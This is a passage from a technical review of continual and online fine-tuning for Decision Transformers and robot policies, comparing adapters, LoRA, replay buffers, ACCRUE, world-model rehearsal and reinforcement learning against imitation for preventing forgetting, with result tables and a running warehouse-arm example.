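A Decision Transformer is simple to pre-train because its supervised loss is stable, it needs no estimates for untried actions, and a single network can learn many tasks from mixed logs. It loses much of this simplicity online, because the methods that reliably improve a model pre-trained on poor logs add either a critic or many extra attempts.

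A Decision Transformer fine-tuned online also loses much of what made it distinctive. After online training, the hopping robot in Zheng and colleagues' experiments behaved almost the same for a wide range of requested returns, as if the network had settled on a single policy. Luo and Zhu's settings for GRPO go further, giving the network only one step of context during online training on 14 of the 17 logs and always using the same initial requested return for a given task. A transformer used this way is close to an ordinary policy network initialized by return-conditioned pre-training.

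It is unclear whether these agents now beat the best critic-based ones. Luo and Zhu's main comparison includes only one critic-based method that doesn't build on a Decision Transformer, IQL, which is older than Cal-QL, RLPD and WSRL. An engineer with one task and a usable critic has little reason to switch to a Decision Transformer. The case is stronger for an engineer who already has a large Decision Transformer that covers many tasks and wants to add another task.

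### Adding a new task with a small module

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper-Decision Transformer for Efficient Online Policy Adaptation*, pre-trained a Decision Transformer on 45 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They then froze the model and inserted an adapter into each block. An adapter is a small pair of layers that compresses the signal, expands it and then rescales it. The adapters have 69,000 weights in total, compared with 13 million in the full model.

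A second network, the hyper-network, generates the adapters' starting weights from one demonstration of the new task, which includes the states and rewards but not the actions. The agent then practises the task and trains only the adapters, with the same relabelling and supervised loss as before.

On five new tasks, average success rose from 0.12 before practice to 0.80 after it. Training all 13 million weights gave 0.46, and the same adapters with random starting weights gave only about 0.15. The starting weights clearly matter more than how few weights are trained. They also explain how the supervised loss could work here, since the agent first succeeded within about 20 to 80 episodes and the buffer soon contained good behaviour to copy. Full training needed more than 1,400 episodes on two of the tasks.

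When the demonstration included the actions, the agent could imitate it, and the difference almost disappeared. The adapters scored 0.93 and full training scored 0.87. These scores cover only the new tasks. Removing the adapters restores the original model exactly, so the agent keeps its old skills as long as something removes the adapters at the right time.

In *Learning to Modulate pre-trained Models in RL*, Schmied, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a Decision Transformer with 40 million weights on 50 simulated tasks. They then compared nine ways of fine-tuning it on logs of new tasks, testing it on both the old tasks and the new ones. Training every weight gave the best results on a single new task. Adapters came second with 2.1% as many trained weights, and LoRA was close behind with 1%. Methods that learn only extra input for the frozen network did much worse on the robot-arm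 tasks, and training only the output layer did worst.

The ranking of the methods changed when the model had to learn ten robot-arm tasks in a row. Full fine-tuning severely damaged performance on the pre-training tasks, and elastic weight consolidation did not prevent this. Schmied and colleagues' method, Learning-to-Modulate, instead keeps a pool of LoRA modules, each with a learned key. At every step, it averages the network's internal representation of recent states and loads the module whose key best matches that average. It kept performance on the pre-training tasks near its earlier level and reached 65% success on the ten new ones.

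With the correct module supplied for each task, success was 76%, close to LoRA's result when it learned each task separately. On six tasks with different simulated bodies, the normalised score rose from 56% to 70%. Most of the remaining loss therefore seems to come from picking the wrong module or sharing one among several tasks, rather than from a weakness in LoRA itself.

### Learning from one log after another

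Without a large pre-trained model, Decision Transformers forget badly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Transformer*, trained one from scratch on six logs in turn, with no online practice. In one set of tasks, a four-legged robot had to run in a different direction each time. The table gives the average return at the end and the average fall on the first five tasks. Adding five sixths of this fall to the final average gives the average just after training on each task:

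| Method (expert logs) | Just after training | Fall by the end | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Decision Transformer | 525 | 460 | 142 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 531 | 467 | 142 |
| Actor-critic agent with replay | 343 | 261 | 126 |
| Separate heads with replay | 514 | 91 | 438 |
| LoRA without replay | 360 | 6 | 355 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Decision Transformers forget more than critic-based agents, but their comparison is weak evidence about which kind of agent forgets more under equal conditions. The critic-based agent used replay, while the plain Decision Transformer did not. The Decision Transformer's performance did fall further, but it had learned each task much better and so had further to fall, and it still finished slightly ahead.

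The version with separate heads gives every task its own input and output layers around a shared transformer. For each new task, it trains a separate teacher model and then trains the shared network to match the teacher. Meanwhile, it replays data from the earlier tasks least like the new one, since similar tasks benefit from the new training anyway.

The LoRA version stores no old data. It blends most of a newly trained model's weights into the shared network and saves a small LoRA module for each task. At rank 4, the modules take up about a sixth of the space of the smallest replay buffer tested. As the table shows, the agent hardly forgot anything but initially learned each task less well.

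LoRA did not always prevent forgetting. When an arm had to reach for six different targets, the final average score was 150, compared with 442 for separate heads. The score fell by 249 according to one of the paper's tables and 149 according to another, a large drop in either case. Blending may be the reason, because each new task changes the network around the saved modules.

*TSN-Affinity* (Żurek, Faber et al., 2026) prevents such changes by freezing weights. For each task, the method selects a sparse subset of the network's weights. Later tasks can use those weights but train only the ones that are still free. Before a new task begins, the method checks whether it resembles an old one, either by testing how well the old subnetwork predicts the actions in the new log or by comparing internal representations. If the match is close enough, the new task shares the old task's copy of the network.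 Otherwise it gets a new copy.

They tested this on logs of five Atari games and three robot-arm tasks. Atari scores are percentages of a target return, and the arm's gap is its average distance from the target, so lower is better:

| Method | Atari copies | Atari score | Arm copies | Arm gap | Arm forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 1 | 18.0 | 1 | 6.66 | 8.98 |
| Training on all logs so far | 1 | 76.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
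| Frozen subnetworks, one copy | 1 | 87.5 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| Sharing by predicted actions | 4 | 89.7 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Sharing by representation | 5 | 89.6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Every version with frozen subnetworks had zero forgetting on Atari, including the one with a single copy. Similarity-based sharing added about two points but used four or five times as many copies. The evidence for sharing is weak because, with five copies for five games or three for three arm tasks, no two tasks shared a copy. Żurek and colleagues also chose the similarity thresholds from several they had tried. Their results are good evidence for keeping tasks apart but much weaker evidence for reusing old skills.

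Zero forgetting also depends on loading the right subnetwork, and in these tests the program is given the identity of each task. Huang and colleagues likewise switch to the matching module for each test. A warehouse arm could get this information from the order if the order names the part. If gaskets and hoses arrive mixed in one bin, the arm has to select the module using its camera, and a wrong choice can look like forgetting. An engineer should therefore measure success twice, once with the correct module supplied and once with the arm selecting it. If only the second score is low, the skills are intact and the selection needs work.

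## Learning tasks one after another with replay and separate parameters

Giving each task its own frozen weights prevents forgetting, but the agent then has to load the right weights for each task. With experience replay, the agent instead keeps one shared network and, while learning a new task, also trains it on a small sample of data from the old ones. Large pre-trained robot policies forget little with replay but most of what they learned without it.

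### What an agent keeps between tasks

Most experiments on task sequences follow a procedure that the warehouse company could also use for gaskets, hoses and bagged bolts:

1. One task becomes available, either as a set of demonstrations or as an environment where the agent can practise.
2. The agent trains on it for a fixed number of steps, starting from the weights it had after the previous task.
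3. The program saves a limited part of the task's data and discards the rest.
4. The engineer tests the agent on every task so far and writes the scores in a new row of the table.
5. The next task arrives, and the agent can no longer practise the earlier ones.

Some experiments allow a fixed amount of storage per task, while others fix the total, so each new task leaves less for earlier ones. The agent usually knows when one task ends and another begins, and at test time a written instruction such as "hang the cup" identifies the task.

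Experiments can easily give the agent information about future tasks by accident. Before training a robot policy, the program rescales the recorded movements to a standard range, using statistics from the data. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, point out that earlier studies calculated these statistics from the whole sequence of tasks in advance, which a deployed robot can't do. In their tests, keeping the first task's statistics throughout worked best. If the program recalculates them for each task, the same network output produces a different movement in each one.

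### Why a few old examples can be enough

Replay adds the old tasks to the training loss:

loss = (1 − f) × average loss on the new task + f × average loss on the stored data

Here f is the share of training that uses stored data. In plain sequential training f is zero, so the loss does not change when the agent gets worse at an old skill.

The two-room delivery robot had learned to drive left in the second room, but training in the similar-looking first room destroyed this skill. Replay needs only one stored example here, because every moment in the second room gives the same sensor reading. If half of the training uses that example, b settles near 0, w moves slowly towards −30, and the robot ends up driving correctly 95% of the time in both rooms. Its success in the second room first falls to about 54%, because b changes much faster than w, so training has to continue long enough for the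 skill to recover.

A warehouse arm never sees exactly the same image twice, so replaying a stored image of one box preserves the arm's behaviour with other boxes only if the network represents them similarly. A large pre-trained model probably represents similar boxes this way more reliably than a small new one, since it has already learned from many images which differences matter.

### Pre-trained robot models on LIBERO

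*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* tests replay on four LIBERO suites, each with ten tasks that the models learn in order by imitation. The two large models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, have about 3 billion weights each. For replay, the program draws equally from the new task and the stored data. The table gives NBT for three training methods, with 1,000 stored samples per task for replay, or about 20% of the data:

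| Method | Pi0, LIBERO-Object | Pi0, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-Object | GR00T, LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.752 | 0.758 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.608 | 0.543 | 0.766 | 0.728 |
| Replay | −0.007 | −0.070 | 0.004 | 0.082 |

On LIBERO-Object, where the robot puts different groceries in a basket, Pi0's success rate was about 0.9 with all three methods. Given the NBT values, this must be the rate just after training on each task, so Pi0 lost about three quarters of its new skill when it trained without replay. The resistance to forgetting in the paper's title depends on replay, since pre-training alone did not provide it.

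Huihan Liu and colleagues then reduced the stored data and compared the large models with three small policies of 15 to 26 million weights. These are the average NBT values over three suites, excluding LIBERO-10:

| Model | 20% stored | 2% stored | 0.2% stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Small transformer | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
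| Small vision transformer | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The advantage of the large models is clearest at 2%. The paper mentions zero forgetting with this little data, but its averages show some forgetting, and the results on LIBERO-10 are worse. GR00T's NBT there was 0.525, higher than the small transformer's 0.382. However, GR00T started with a higher success rate and lost a smaller share of it, about 61% of 0.854, while the small transformer lost about 95% of 0.403.

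At 0.2%, the buffer holds ten single moments per task. On the tenth task, Pi0 would draw roughly 40,000 samples from a buffer of 90 moments, so it would train on each one more than 400 times. The model can memorise the right action at those moments and still forget the rest of the movement.

Pre-training only partly explains why the large models forget less. Size also seems to help. Among versions of Pi0 trained from scratch, NBT fell from 0.11 for the smallest to −0.05 for the largest. The training method may matter too. GR00T's vision and language parts stayed frozen, and Pi0 used LoRA for its language part and action head, whereas training updated most of the small policies' weights.

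Pi0 quickly regained some skills it seemed to have lost. Huihan Liu and colleagues took its vision and language part after it had learned a later task with the 0.2% buffer, and retrained the model on the earlier task. It regained its best earlier performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. The small transformer needed 33% on one suite and 136% to 187% on the other three.

They conclude that much of the knowledge was still in the model. This is plausible, but a model that has practised more LIBERO tasks may also learn any LIBERO task faster. They did not compare the retraining with learning a new task at the same stage. The retraining used the complete original dataset, so an agent that has discarded its data can't recover this way.

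### The same method on real robots

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on two real robot arms with another large model, π0.5. The model learned five one-armed tasks in turn, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, and in a separate run learned five two-armed tasks. Scores range from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for steps such as grasping a cup.

| Training | One arm: final score | One arm: change since learned | Two arms: final score | Two arms: change since learned |
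|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| With replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because their tasks resemble each other and may overlap with the pre-training data. The comparison doesn't test this cleanly, since all of π0.5's weights were trained, while most of Pi0's network was trained with LoRA. Replay's advantage over joint training on all tasks also needs more evidence, because each method had only one training run. In the one-armed set, the advantage comes almost entirely from a button-pressing task, where replay scored 100 and joint training scored 33.3.

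The experiment varies the amount of stored data separately from how often the program uses it. Storing the equivalent of 20% of one task's demonstrations, shared among all the old tasks, gave an average change of +1.5 points. The change was +0.25 with 2% and −8.95 with 0.2%. By the paper's formula, the 0.2% setting leaves one demonstration per task. One demonstration does far better than ten scattered moments did on LIBERO, perhaps because it covers a task from start to finish.

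Using the stored data too rarely did more damage than storing little of it. With the 20% buffer, the average change was −21.1 points when 5% of batches came from old tasks and −8.75 when 10% did. Forgetting disappeared when 20% of batches came from old tasks. At 50%, old skills improved, but the robot learned new tasks less well.

When one-armed and two-armed tasks alternated, 20% replay was no longer enough. Training on one-armed tasks taught the model to keep the other arm still, which damaged its two-armed skills. Zhu and colleagues raised the replay share to 30% and sampled two-armed tasks twice as often as one-armed ones. After all ten tasks, the average change was −2.7 points.

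*Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) reports that a small subset of old data is critical for preserving earlier skills, especially when the replay buffer is small or the tasks conflict. However, finding this subset requires processing the past datasets again before every new task, so they must still be kept.

### When the buffer discards the oldest data

Off-policy reinforcement learning agents already have a replay buffer, but the usual kind protects old skills only for a while. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to park in spaces at four angles in turn, from perpendicular to parallel, for 500,000 steps each.

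Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm, stored the latest million steps in its replay buffer. It kept its perpendicular parking skill after the first change of task and began to lose it only around step 1.25 million. By then, half of the perpendicular parking data had left the buffer, and the other half, which made up a quarter of the buffer's contents, would be gone by step 1.5 million.

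PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the skill as soon as the task changed. So did Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent inside it. Adding elastic weight consolidation to PPO improved its backward transfer only from −0.90 to −0.76 at best. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, all three algorithms did about as well as when they learned each task separately. The networks could evidently hold all four skills, so the loss came from training on the tasks in sequence.

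A buffer that reserves space for each task would avoid this problem for off-policy agents, but replay can't fix a badly chosen reward. All three algorithms did poorly at parallel parking even when they trained only on that task, partly because the reward was designed for perpendicular spaces and penalised a car that was correctly parked but facing the other way.

### ACCRUE: different training for old and new tasks

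Reserving space for old experience is not always enough in reinforcement learning, because the agent can learn the wrong thing from it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ACCRUE*, treat old and new data differently. They add a small actor and critic to a large robot model, and the agent carries both networks from task to task. Each task proceeds as follows:

1. People record between 1 and 50 demonstrations. The engineer fine-tunes the large model on these and on all earlier demonstrations, then freezes it.
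2. The actor and critic start from their weights at the end of the previous task. They receive images through a separate frozen encoder, so the stored image features stay valid when the large model changes.
3. The program runs the previous actor on the stored moments from earlier tasks and saves its actions as targets.
4. The robot practises the new task, at first with the large model alone. After this warm-up, the large model proposes a short run of movements at each decision and the actor adjusts it.
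5. The critic trains only on data from the new task. The actor trains on equal numbers of new and old samples, with a different loss for each.
6. The program keeps the last 20 to 100 episodes of the task for later.

With a for the actor's action and ã for the large model's proposal, the two losses are:

new-task loss = −Q(s, a, ã) + β × (a − ã)²

old-task loss = (a − saved action)²

On the new task, the actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly and that stay fairly close to the proposal. On old tasks, it is trained only to reproduce the previous actor's actions. The total loss is the new-task loss plus λ times the old-task loss.

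Kim and colleagues don't trust the critic on old tasks because the few stored episodes may not cover those tasks well enough to keep its estimates accurate. Suppose the warehouse arm has learned to handle gaskets and is now learning to handle hoses, which need a strong twist. As the critic's weights change, it may start to overrate strong twists for gaskets too. An actor that maximised these estimates on the stored gasket data would learn to twist gaskets and drop them. Training the actor on the saved actions avoids this risk because they come from an actor that could already handle gaskets.

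The simulated experiments used three assembly tasks from a benchmark called FORGE and five-task sequences from another called AutoMate, with four sequences of each:

| Method | FORGE: NBT | FORGE: final success | AutoMate: NBT | AutoMate: final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | – | 0.687 | – | 0.757 |
| Inherited actor and critic, no protection | 0.427 | 0.685 | 0.178 | 0.765 |
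| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.217 | 0.603 | 0.075 | 0.699 |
| Reinforcement learning on old data too | 0.518 | 0.626 | 0.167 | 0.779 |
| ACCRUE | 0.065 | 0.917 | 0.047 | 0.863 |
| Separate actor and critic for each task | – | 0.919 | – | 0.879 |

On FORGE, reinforcement learning on the old data did no better than no protection, even though it stored as many episodes as ACCRUE, which is good evidence for using saved actions. ACCRUE also learned new tasks faster than an agent that started each one with a fresh actor and critic. Its success rate averaged over training was 0.823 versus 0.741 on FORGE, and 0.848 versus 0.807 on AutoMate. Sequential on-policy training (covered in the next section) had a slightly lower NBT but much lower final success with the same amount of practice.

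The evidence for excluding old data from the critic's training is weaker. On one FORGE sequence, including old data lowered final success from 0.961 to 0.925. But when Kim and colleagues varied the number of stored episodes on the same sequence, their standard setting of 100 also scored 0.925, so the difference may be noise. In that test, final success rose from 0.847 with 10 stored episodes to 0.900 with 50.

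On a real arm, ACCRUE learned a sequence of three insertion tasks and another of five assemblies, with only 20 stored episodes per task. After the first task in each sequence, it needed 31.0% to 68.5% less robot time than a fresh actor and critic to reach 19 successes in 20 attempts. These savings exclude the time people spent recording demonstrations. On earlier tasks it succeeded in 97% of trials on average, and never in fewer than 18 of 20. Kim and colleagues did not run an unprotected agent on the real arm, so it isn't clear how much the saved actions contributed to that retention. The tasks were also closely related, and the agent was told when each one began.

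### Dream to Remember: rehearsing in a learned world model

A company that can't keep episodes of old tasks might be able to generate them. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) freeze the weights of a policy that turns random noise into actions, and train a small steering module to choose the noise. The module can still forget old tasks.

To prevent this, the method uses a frozen world model, a network that predicts what the robot would observe after an action. The method also stores the opening images of each old task. Starting from these images, the previous steering module performs the task inside the world model, and a KL penalty keeps the new module close to the old one in the simulated states.

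In the main test, Pi0 had already learned four LIBERO suites and then had to learn eight tasks from another part of LIBERO. The steering module practised these in the simulator and used the world model only for rehearsal. The table gives final success on the eight tasks, the average drop since the agent learned each one, and the change on the four original suites:

| Method | Final success | Drop since learned | Change on original suites | Stored images |
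|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Pi0 | 10.4% | – | 0 points | None |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.0% | 61.4 points | −41.6 points | None |
| Steering without rehearsal | 16.9% | 78.3 points | −30.8 points | None |
| KL penalty on opening images only | 36.4% | 52.5 points | −20.9 points | About 400 |
| KL penalty on stored episodes | 73.9% | 11.6 points | +2.0 points | About 59,000 |
| Dream to Remember | 74.9% | 8.3 points | +1.6 points | About 400 |
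| Separate module for each task | 91.3% | 0 points | – | None |

DSRL, which steers without rehearsal, dropped 78.3 points. LoRA fine-tuning also lost nearly everything it had learned, but it dropped fewer points, mainly because it had learned less. It averaged 54.7% just after each task, compared with 85.4% for DSRL.

Rehearsal works even with a fairly poor world model. In Tharwat and colleagues' experiments, policies trained to imitate real demonstrations of the new tasks succeeded 74.9% of the time, while those trained on the world model's versions of the same demonstrations succeeded only 19.6% of the time. An agent that practised new tasks in this model would learn to exploit its errors. Rehearsal requires less accuracy because the imagined states only have to resemble those in which the old behaviour needs protection. Drama did not use its world model to rehearse old tasks, which helps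 explain why the model did not prevent forgetting in the parking study.

The method saves less storage than the number of images suggests. At the steering module's 64 × 64 resolution, 59,000 uncompressed colour images take up only about 0.7 gigabytes, and the company also has to store and run the world model. The method is more attractive when privacy rules forbid keeping whole episodes. The LIBERO results come from one trained model per method, so the small advantage over stored episodes may be due to chance.

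In a test with a better world model and a real robot arm, the agent learned three tasks entirely from experience simulated by that model. With rehearsal, its final success rate averaged 30 percentage points above the original policy's, compared with 15 points without rehearsal.

ACCRUE and Dream to Remember differ on whether to inherit weights. Tharwat and colleagues start a new steering module for every task and rely only on the KL penalty to carry over the old behaviour. On LIBERO this gave 74.9% final success, compared with 66.8% when the module continued from its old weights. Kim and colleagues found that networks with inherited weights learned faster. Their assembly tasks were more alike and robot time was scarcer, so inheriting weights helped more. The two results don't conflict, but an engineer with a new set of tasks should probably try both approaches.

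### Separate parameters for each task

In both sets of simulated experiments, separate networks for each task had slightly or much higher final success than a shared one. Storage grows with every task, and normally the tasks can't help each other. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce both costs. Their agent learns the first task normally and freezes those weights as a base. For each later task k, it learns a vector v of changes to the weights and a mixture of the earlier vectors:

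weights for task k = base + α₁v₁ + … + αₖ₋₁vₖ₋₁ + vₖ

The agent learns the coefficients α, which add up to 1, together with vₖ. The first vector is all zeros, so the agent can ignore its earlier tasks by giving that vector all the weight. When the pool exceeds a limit (5 vectors in the Atari experiments), the program replaces the two most similar vectors with their average. This changes the vectors that produced the old policies, so an agent that needs those policies intact has to store them separately.

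Across a series of robot-arm tasks and variants of two Atari games, average success was 0.750 with task-specific weights, compared with 0.703 from simply saving a copy of the network after each task. How much earlier learning helped with new tasks depended heavily on the sequence. Forward transfer, where 0 means learning no faster than from scratch, was 0.77 for variants of Space Invaders and about zero for the robot arm.

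When Hu, Lian and colleagues used the last policy for all tasks, average success was 0.397, so their method's good result depends on loading the right weights for each task. PackNet, an older method that reserves part of a shared network for each task, had almost no forgetting on the game Freeway, but its success rate was 0.277, compared with 0.792 for the new method.

### Choosing by storage, task labels and transfer

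| Method | What the company stores | Task labels | Help with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of demonstrations | Some demonstrations of every task | An instruction for each task | Good on real robots: about the same as plain sequential training on one-armed tasks, somewhat better on two-armed ones |
| Buffer of recent experience | The latest steps only | None | Some between similar parking angles |
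| ACCRUE | All demonstrations and 20–100 episodes per task | Known task changes and an instruction | 31.0–68.5% less robot time on related tasks |
| Dream to Remember | Opening images and a world model | Known task changes and an instruction | None on LIBERO, where tasks learned in sequence and alone scored about the same |
| Separate parameters | One module or set of weights per task | The right label at every use | None by default; with shared vectors it varies by task |

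Replay is the natural first choice for a warehouse arm that learns from demonstrations. It needs no new network, and a few complete demonstrations per part may be enough if they are replayed often. If the arm learns from rewards, using the saved actions from old episodes, as ACCRUE does, is safer than further reinforcement learning on those episodes. Separate modules make sense when each order names the part and forgetting a skill would be expensive.

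None of the replay experiments on robots ran for more than ten tasks. After a hundred tasks, the fixed storage that Zhu and colleagues used for one-armed tasks would hold one demonstration per task. If 20% of training went to replay, each old task would get about 0.2% of all training. The company could store more and replay more often, but learning each new part would then take longer.

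## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

Replay protects old skills only if the company keeps some data from every task. Several recent papers suggest avoiding this requirement by learning new tasks with on-policy reinforcement learning, which they claim damages old skills much less than imitation does. Experiments with language models, image models and robot policies support the claim. But on a 2026 benchmark of newer and more varied tasks, reinforcement learning also caused heavy forgetting.

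### How practice can change a policy less than copying

Suppose the warehouse arm has three ways to pick up a gasket. It usually pinches the edge, which fails. Sometimes it hooks the gasket through the hole or scoops it up from below, and both of these work. The operator who records demonstrations always scoops. The table compares the arm before training with the arm after practice and after imitation, stopping each when 99% of its grips are of the kind that the training encourages:

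| | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinch the edge (fails) | 65% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Hook through the hole (works) | 30% | 84.9% | 0.3% |
| Scoop from below (works) | 5% | 14.1% | 99% |
| KL(old‖new) | – | 2.35 | 4.18 |
| KL(new‖old) | – | 0.99 | 2.91 |

Reinforcement learning samples the arm's own grips and makes the successful ones more likely, so the arm mostly ends up hooking, which it already did fairly often. Imitation pushes it towards a grip it hardly ever used. Both policies solve the task, but the one trained by imitation has moved much further from the original policy.

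The reinforcement learning column assumes that the two successful grips keep their original proportions, as they would if the program discarded failed attempts and copied the rest. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that this filtering produces the policy with the smallest KL(new‖old) among all policies that always succeed. They extend the result to policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, but under simplifying conditions that large neural networks don't generally meet.

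KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(old‖new) averages over the actions the old policy would take, and KL(new‖old) averages over those the new policy would take. Shenfeld and colleagues use KL(new‖old) in their theorem but KL(old‖new) to predict forgetting in their experiments. They call KL(old‖new) "forward" KL, while Hu, Shim and colleagues use that name for KL(new‖old).

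The mathematics covers only the new task, handling gaskets. The arm uses the same weights to handle boxes, so learning the new task could make it worse at the old one, and only experiments can show whether and how much it does.

### Comparisons on language models

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained the robot model OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They tried dozens of settings for both reinforcement learning and imitation, to compare forgetting at the same level of new skill. Old skills stayed nearly unchanged as the new one improved under reinforcement learning, but declined under imitation, most steeply in the mathematics experiment.

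Reinforcement learning could forget less because the model trains on its own answers, or because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. On the science questions, an algorithm that imitated only the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. An algorithm that learned from right and wrong answers from outside sources forgot about as much as plain imitation. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers, known as on-policy data.

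Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks. When they trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on an arithmetic puzzle, GRPO raised its success rate by 60.4 percentage points and its average on other tasks by 0.5. Imitating a larger model's correct answers raised the success rate by 25.5 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4.

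They also found that forgetting was mild or absent when the program collected new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, so the data need not be completely fresh. Copying correct answers that the model had produced before training still caused severe forgetting. A warehouse arm could use a similar schedule, practising during the day and training at night to copy its successful attempts.

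Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. With imitation, accuracy on the science set fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end, and the average over all seven sets was 54.0%, compared with 62.9% for imitation on all the sets together. With reinforcement learning and no replay, the model did about as well as with joint training. Reinforcement learning also raised its score on a general test of university-level knowledge from 52.1% to 54.2%, while imitation lowered it to 40.1%.

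Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning, which probably exaggerates the difference in forgetting but is unlikely to explain all of it. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for imitation, the models forgot less but could not reach the same performance on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

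### What the KL divergence predicts

All three groups found that reinforcement learning preserves old skills without much help from an explicit KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty. Chen and colleagues removed theirs with little effect, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Lai and colleagues concluded that the penalty was not the main reason old skills were preserved. The groups disagree about whether the KL divergence from training, with or without a penalty, explains the forgetting.

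Shenfeld and colleagues studied this with a small image network that could classify clothes and tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They then trained it only on the digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could be perfect. Across all the training runs, KL(old‖new) on the digits predicted how much worse the network became at classifying clothes (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). KL(new‖old) reached 0.93, and no measure of change in the weights exceeded 0.58.

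They then calculated the labels that would make the network perfect with the smallest possible KL divergence. A network that imitated these labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the experiment changes the KL divergence while keeping imitation as the training method. Imitation causes little forgetting if the demonstrations are close enough to what the policy would already do.

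The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.71, and Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. In one comparison on general-knowledge questions, training a model to imitate the larger model gave a higher KL divergence than training it on its own earlier answers (48.4 versus 39.3), but performance on other tasks fell less (28.9 points versus 34.6).

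Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different tasks. In Chen and colleagues' results, one model had a KL divergence of 34.9 after GRPO on the arithmetic puzzle and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After copying its own answers to general-knowledge questions, the same model had a KL divergence of 3.0 but lost 14.0 points. KL divergence on the new task may help an engineer rank training runs on that task, but the same value can come with a very different amount of forgetting when the model is trained on another task.

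Lai and colleagues argue instead that reinforcement learning forgets less because it concentrates its updates on questions the model can already sometimes answer, so the hardest questions cause little forgetting. In GRPO, if all eight answers to a question receive zero reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the policy. This explanation is largely compatible with the on-policy one, since in both cases the model learns from answers it could already give.

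Reinforcement learning protects old skills only under some conditions. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as a curve with either one peak or two. With one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than imitation, because the whole peak had to move to the new target. With two peaks, it moved one and left the other almost intact, but it began to forget here too when they placed the target further away. The simulation has no states or separate tasks, so it only illustrates how these differences could arise.

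### Robot models that practise one task after another

*Simple Recipe Works* tests the idea on sequences of robot tasks. Hu and colleagues trained three vision-language-action models in simulation with GRPO, LoRA at rank 32 and no KL penalty. The robot practised each task for between 3,840 and 10,240 episodes, with a reward of 1 for success. It then went on to the next task with the same LoRA weights and no old data. The table gives success rates and changes in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

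| Benchmark and model | Before | After | Joint training | NBT | Change in zero-shot success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT | 56.9 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT | 55.6 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 1.0 | +5.8 |
| LIBERO long tasks, OpenVLA-OFT | 83.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 | −2.4 | +3.3 |
| RoboCasa, Pi0 | 18.9 | 29.5 | 31.4 | −0.1 | +2.7 |
| ManiSkill, OpenVLA | 51.6 | 70.9 | 72.8 | −1.0 | +11.0 |

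The agents forgot almost nothing and improved on tasks they had never practised. On LIBERO-Spatial, zero-shot success reached 57.1%, compared with 51.2% after joint training on all five tasks. Hu and colleagues have no firm explanation for this advantage. In the three settings where joint training had the largest lead, doubling practice on the weakest task closed the gap.

Hu and colleagues compared eight methods on the LIBERO suites. Five were plain sequential training, joint training, two forms of replay, and a separate LoRA module for each task. The other three restrained the weights through elastic weight consolidation, lower learning rates for the pre-trained layers, or keeping only half of each weight update. On LIBERO-Spatial, replaying expert demonstrations gave 80.2% and separate modules gave 79.6%, both close to plain training. The three methods that restrained the weights reached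 only 66% to 70%. There was little forgetting to prevent, so the restraints mainly slowed learning.

The result also held when Hu and colleagues changed the camera position, the lighting, the robot's position or the order of the tasks, with NBT never exceeding 1.6 points. Retention stayed high over a sequence of 30 tasks from the three LIBERO suites, too. With only three runs per setting, small differences between methods mean little, but forgetting on the scale that imitation causes would have been obvious.

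### Removing one ingredient at a time

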